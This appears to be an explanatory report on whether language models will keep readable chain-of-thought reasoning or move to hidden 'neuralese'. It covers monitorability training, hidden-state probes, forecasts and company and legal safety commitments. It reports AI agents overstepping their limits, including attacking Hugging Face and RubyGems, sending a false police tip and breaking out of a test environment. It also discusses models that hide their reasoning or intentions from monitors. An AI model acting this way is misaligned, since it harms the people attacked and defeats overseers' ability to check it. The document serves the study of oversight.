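The researchers tested this training method on three models whose reasoning they had made harder to monitor by compressing it, training against a monitor, or training on synthetic documents. The method made all three easier to monitor. In models whose reasoning had not been altered in these ways, it also helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

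This is encouraging because it means the loss of monitorability from later training need not be permanent. But the method only strengthens a model's habit of writing out its reasoning, and the model could still reason without doing so. Reasoning can also predict an answer well without giving the motive for it, so a high score would not prove that the model had written down everything relevant. With a recurrent model, overseers would depend entirely on this kind of training, because the architecture would not limit how much the model could reason without writing it down.

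### Reading hidden states instead of text

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network's hidden states represent. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state *h* and calculates a score:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that the score is high for examples of one kind, such as deceptive answers, and low for others. Computing the score for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 multiplications, compared with billions in a forward pass. A probe doesn't require the model to write anything, so it could in principle work on looped and recurrent models too.

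OpenAI already uses probes as the lowest layer of its internal monitoring, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The layers above are a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people. Barlark reports that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan also points to monitors that inspect hidden states directly.

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. People reading a model's written reasoning can notice things they hadn't thought to look for, as investigators did when they read the agents' reasoning after the Hugging Face break-in. Developers would also have few examples of the rarest and most dangerous behaviour to train a probe on. In a looped model, the same layer handles different intermediate results on each pass, so a probe that works after the first loop may not work after the fourth.

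Researchers can turn some hidden states back into words. A looped model with an exit after each loop produces a token prediction at every exit, so an overseer can watch its best guess change. These predictions show the model's intermediate results, but not how it computed them. In the experiments with Coconut and the Hybrid Reasoning Agents, researchers could also translate hidden steps into tokens.

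However, both designs learned from written solutions, and the agents' training kept each hidden step close to a token. A developer could keep that constraint to make hidden reasoning partly readable, which fits Korbak and colleagues' suggestion to study hybrid designs. But hidden states gain less over text the closer they stay to tokens, and no such translation exists for the extra capacity that makes neuralese attractive.

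Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that interpretability would need further breakthroughs before it became a practical way to oversee agents. Companies have since used probes, but as one layer among several, and the systems around them still read text. No public test seems to have compared probes with text monitors on a model that reasons at length in hidden states. Guan and colleagues' suite could be used for that comparison, since its score works for any kind of evidence, including hidden states. For now, interpretability can supplement written reasoning, but a laboratory that gave up the text because it expected to read hidden states would be relying on methods nobody has shown to work for that purpose.

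## Forecasts, commercial incentives and safety commitments

Transformers and written reasoning have so far held up well against forecasts with specific dates, but whether several of those forecasts prove right depends on whether a few loops count as neuralese. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep reasoning readable. Some have made promises about it, but none has set a minimum level of monitorability that an outsider could check or enforce.

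### The forecasts

The best-known forecast comes from *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. They wrote that leading companies had not, to their knowledge, put neuralese into their frontier models, probably because the performance gain was small compared with the loss of training efficiency. They forecast that by April 2027 research would have "decreased the efficiency loss and increased the performance gain". They gave no figures for either, so nobody can check the forecast precisely.

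With four months to go, the published evidence supports the first half better than the second. Huang and colleagues reduced the compute needed to train with recurrence to about twice the usual amount per token, but the gain at equal compute was small. No leading company has said it uses this kind of recurrence.

The forecasters described other ways to reach a similar result. Models might learn to think in artificial languages that people can't read, or companies might train chains of thought to look nice until models learned to communicate secretly through harmless-looking text. They also thought a better outcome was possible, in which the first AIs to automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English. Late 2026 is closer to that outcome than to the others, but the decline in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra made it less close.

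Other forecasts come from prediction markets, where prices reflect what traders collectively expect. In late 2025, a market on when the public would first get "an AI model using neuralese recurrence" pointed to 11 October 2027. Read literally, the question doesn't require a large or useful model, so a small research release might be enough.

Fabien Roger's prediction market is on whether early transformative AIs, roughly the first systems to change research or the economy on a very large scale, will reason in text. To count, an AI must stay within his limit of 100,000 serial operations without text and use at least a million in total to produce an answer. A model like Qwen3-235B, with 470 serial operations per token, reaches a million after about 2,100 tokens. If today's leading models counted as transformative, the public evidence would favour a "yes" resolution.

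Two further forecasts concern the transformer itself. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, created a prediction market on whether transformer-based architectures would still lead language modelling by 2026. Judging by the public evidence, they did. The computer scientist Jonathan Frankle bet Sasha Rush, also a computer scientist, that a "Transformer-like" model would still hold the state of the art on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027.

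Frankle will very probably win. Nearly all the models in Raschka's count use attention, and Rush's best argument relies on hybrids such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, in which most layers are recurrent. But the term "Transformer-like" seems broad enough to include these hybrids, since the rest of each model still follows the transformer's design. Companies keep the designs of the leading closed models secret, though, so a strict judge could not be sure which architecture holds the state of the art.

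### Whether a few loops count

*AI 2027* describes neuralese as passing a model's internal state back to its early layers. Taken literally, this description includes looping, because a looped model also sends the output of later layers back to earlier ones without writing a token. On that reading, Astra fulfilled the forecast in September 2026, seven months early, if the reports about its design are right.

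The rest of the passage shows that the intended meaning is narrower. It uses Coconut as the example and says efficiency is lost because the model can no longer predict many tokens in parallel. Looping doesn't have that drawback. Kokotajlo also thanked Pachocki for keeping Astra's depth low, which fits the narrower meaning.

A numerical limit avoids some of this ambiguity. Rauno Arike, who wrote *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, lowered Roger's limit from 100,000 operations to 10,000. He thought the original too generous because reasoning models perform at most about 500 operations in a forward pass. The table applies both limits, counting five operations per layer. The figure for Astra assumes that GPT-4 had 100 layers and that Astra has the greatest depth OpenAI's statement allows.

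| Design | Serial operations without text | Above 10,000? | Above 100,000? | Transformer-like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 465 | No | No | Depends on the status of hybrids |
| GPT-6 Astra, 200 layer computations | 1,000 | No | No | Yes |
| 94 layers looped 25 times | 11,750 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 94 layers, 50 hidden steps in a row | 23,500 | Yes | No | Arguable |
| 94 layers, 1,000 hidden steps in a row | 470,000 | Yes | Yes | Arguable |

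The third row shows that the two kinds of forecast are separate, since a heavily looped model could settle Frankle's bet in the transformer's favor and still count as neuralese by Arike's limit. The figure for Kimi assumes that the recurrent layers' updates run in parallel. If they were counted one after another, the chain would be as long as the text. Loops that share storage for past hidden states are harder to classify, because their chains really can grow with the length of the answer.

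A few loops do not count as neuralese under either limit. The numerical definitions are better for judging forecasts about oversight because they measure how much hidden reasoning a model can do.

### Arike's 13 arguments

Arike collected arguments he had heard from several people, six for a transition to neuralese and seven against it, and did not try to reach a verdict.

| What the arguments rest on | For a transition | Against a transition |
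|---|---|---|
| Computation and training | Text discards most of the information in a hidden state. Post-training is growing. Training may find good reasoning methods more easily in the weights than in tokens. In the limit, hidden reasoning can do all that written reasoning can, and more. | Recurrence prevents parallel training. Deeper models can process less data in a training run of fixed length. |
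| The research record | Many groups are working on recurrent language models. | Decades of attempts have not solved the problems of stability and efficiency. |
| Human thought | Some people seem to think without words. | Most people think in words and find it useful to write things down. |
| Language and incentives | None | Natural language suits the available data. Readable reasoning has business value. It also has safety value. |

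The arguments about language and incentives all favor readable reasoning over neuralese. The case for neuralese rests on expected gains in capability, so the incentives matter most if those gains are modest.

### The stock of human text

Arike credits AI researcher James Chua with the argument that natural language is a strong local optimum, meaning that small moves away from it make a model worse even if a very different approach might be better. Models learn during pretraining from the vast amount of step-by-step reasoning that people have written down, but no comparable collection of reasoning in hidden states exists. A recurrent model would therefore have to learn a new way of thinking after pretraining, and this retraining might cost more than it saves when the model is in use.

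Models also have to produce essays, emails and code. A model that reasons in concepts far from human language has to translate them for every answer, while one whose concepts stay close to language gains less from reasoning in hidden steps. The Hybrid Reasoning Agents fit the second case, since tokens could replace their hidden steps with little loss of accuracy.

One reply, which Arike takes from a report by Eric Drexler, is that it would be strange if tokens that stand for speech sounds were the best medium for machines that can use rich lists of numbers. This is a fair reason to doubt that text is the best medium, but it doesn't show how a developer would get from text to something better.

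A stronger objection is that a model can use both text and hidden states. The design in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* keeps the written tokens and passes a hidden state alongside them, so it can still learn from all the existing text. The stock of human writing is therefore a good reason to keep text, but only a weak reason not to add a hidden state. This matters for oversight because a model with that addition no longer needs to write its reasoning down.

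### The value of reasoning that people can read

Readable reasoning makes a model more capable for some customers, because it helps them find out why the model ignored an instruction and how to improve a prompt. One user described moving a task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though it was no smarter than the alternative, because its interface made it much easier to write prompts that drew on the model's intelligence.

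Laboratories have more to lose than customers from a switch away from readable reasoning. Their researchers can read the reasoning to find a model's weaknesses and design training to address them, and Arike now considers this one of the stronger arguments against a switch. Some safety methods also use the text. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers check a model's output for misuse as it appears, and OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains models on reasoning traces.

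Many customers never see a model's raw reasoning, so its value to them is easy to overstate. OpenAI has hidden it since o1-preview, its first reasoning model. According to Pachocki, the company did this mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to supervise it, and secondarily to stop competitors from training their own models on it. Customers who never see the raw reasoning would hardly notice if it disappeared, and they might welcome faster answers.

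Companies also need records when something goes wrong. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that AI must not gain capability by becoming less scrutable. It lists incidents from 2026 in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face and the software service RubyGems, Anthropic agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies. A developer that could not explain such behaviour to customers or a court would be in a difficult position, so the incentive to keep records probably grows as agents take on more work.

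### The cost of leaving familiar tools

Companies have spent years solving the transformer's practical problems, and a very different design would bring new ones. In Arike's example, the best surrounding software for a coding agent whose model reasons in hidden states might look nothing like today's. He concludes that a new architecture may need to perform much better than the transformer before laboratories pay attention to it.

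This barrier still exists but is getting lower, as Moonshot showed by quickly writing the missing software for Kimi K3's recurrent layers. Reliance on familiar tools will therefore probably delay a profitable change of architecture less than it would have a few years ago.

### What OpenAI has promised

In the Astra system card, OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a "core goal" of its research and says it also needs auditing methods that don't depend on the chain of thought. OpenAI released the model even though the card, as quoted by Gizmodo, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Outsiders can't tell from such a goal which test result would keep the company from releasing a model.

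OpenAI has the measurements it would need to set a limit, such as a minimum score for its monitors or a maximum length of task that a model may solve without writing out its reasoning. A one-hour maximum would have allowed Astra, which reached about 31 minutes in the UK AI Security Institute's test. If the trend suggested by OpenAI's figures continues, a later model would exceed that maximum in 2027.

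*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) offers a less arbitrary way to choose the limit. It proposes a two-part safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. The developer first shows that the model has no dangerous capabilities without a chain of thought, and then that a monitor can detect any that the chain of thought makes possible. The limit would then be the point where the first part fails, and more hidden computation of any kind brings that point closer.

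In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and describes monitorability as a core pillar of them.

In his essay, Pachocki says that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He gives no threshold for this either, but he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. He also thinks broader action is required, and wants today's company frameworks to become mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

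OpenAI has also made two more specific promises. In March 2026 it described an "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier models. In its announcement of the open monitorability tests, it said only that it aims to avoid "strong" pressure of this kind. These promises matter because such pressure could teach a model to hide its intentions. But they cover only how OpenAI trains the chain of thought, not which architecture it uses, so the company could keep both and still build a model that reasons in hidden states.

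The other promise is to publish results. OpenAI will report monitorability in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models, and it has added results to the cards of older models back to o3. It has also promised figures on how well models control their chains of thought, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anyone can check whether these numbers appear. However, the monitorability pledge holds only while the chain of thought remains "an important layer" in OpenAI's safety strategy, so it could lapse if the company gives up on readable reasoning, just when the public would most need the figures.

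### Other companies

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) comes closest to a common position. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The brief calls chain-of-thought monitoring a fragile capability that companies could easily lose through their development choices. It recommends that companies publish standard tests, report the results "as appropriate" and, "all else equal", prefer not to train chains of thought to look nice. These qualifications let each company decide when the recommendations apply. Moonshot and Z.ai, whose open-weight models compete with members' models, do not belong to the forum.

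Anthropic has based its public case more on its safeguards as a whole. TNW's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held. draganover notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published perplexity figures for their pretrained models and are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. draganover also asks every frontier laboratory to publish how perplexity relates to what its models can do without writing out their reasoning, as OpenAI has done. This would be useful because it would show whether a new architecture had raised hidden reasoning above the trend.

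Outside testing can make up for some of what companies leave out. The UK AI Security Institute has tracked monitorability in its pre-release tests since May 2026, when it warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode without effective intervention. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises its December findings, which bear out that warning. The institute can measure the decline, but these reports do not oblige companies to reverse it.

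### Legal duties

Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time they put a model on the market. Constantin explains that the report must cover the company's evaluations, its safety measures and any reports from outside evaluators. It must also include five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that outsiders can judge the work. OpenAI has signed the full code.

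Signing the code is voluntary, but the code is a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, so its reporting duty has more force than a promise in a blog post. The AI Office can also easily check whether a report arrived on time. Constantin does not describe any minimum level of monitorability in the code. An assessor would also learn less from samples of inputs and outputs if the model reasons in hidden states, because the samples would not show the steps in between.

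OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company plans to comply with the EU rules and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It mainly covers released models, but in some cases it also covers internal use, where a model might get around oversight mechanisms. Covering internal use matters because a company could use a hard-to-monitor model for its own research long before selling it. When it published the framework in May, OpenAI (2026) separated these legal requirements from its Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond them.

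| Commitment or duty | Binding? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving monitorability as a "core goal" (OpenAI) | No | No, because a goal sets no minimum score |
| Withhold scaling "as needed" (Pachocki) | No | No, because there is no threshold |
| No direct training pressure on chains of thought (OpenAI) | No | Only with access to training records |
| Monitorability results in system cards (OpenAI) | No, and conditional | Yes |
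| Frontier Model Forum norms | No | Partly |
| Model Report under the EU code | Yes, for signatories | By the AI Office |

Only one of these commitments and duties is binding, and it concerns disclosure. None of them would stop a company from releasing a model with long chains of hidden reasoning, provided it filed the required documents.

### Whether a company would give up a large gain

OpenAI has already made some sacrifices to keep reasoning readable. It hid the chain of thought from customers who wanted to see it, and it gave up whatever it might have gained by training it directly. According to Fortune, several of its researchers said it limited the looping in Astra for the same reason. OpenAI put the compute overhead of its new safety monitoring at 20%. If Pachocki is right that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit progress, a company may be unable to safely use a more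 capable model that nobody can monitor.

These overheads are modest, however. A company that accepts a 20% overhead might still adopt a design that made its training several times more efficient, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was larger than that. Some observers expect even the most cautious developers to adopt neuralese if it brings a breakthrough, once they have fixed any immediate problems in the models' behaviour. Arike agrees, and expects efficiency to decide the outcome.

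Pachocki gives reasons to expect this in his own essay. He explains that OpenAI sought far more compute than planned, and now focuses on automating AI research, because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AIs. A company could use the same argument to justify a powerful model whose reasoning it can't read, although Pachocki warns against letting defence become an excuse for recklessness. TNW reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are heading towards stock market listings, which will bring investors with an interest in growth.

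If the gain from giving up readable reasoning is large, the sceptics have the better case, since no company has yet turned down such a gain to keep its reasoning readable. If the gain is small, the commercial value of readable text and the risk to a company's reputation could well be enough to keep reasoning readable. A shared rule would help in the cases between, because a company gives up less when its competitors accept the same limit. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, expect monitoring to matter more as AI systems take on work with higher stakes. Companies would give up little by agreeing to such a rule now, while the measured benefit of token-to-token recurrence is still small. After a breakthrough, the company that made it would have the most to lose by agreeing.
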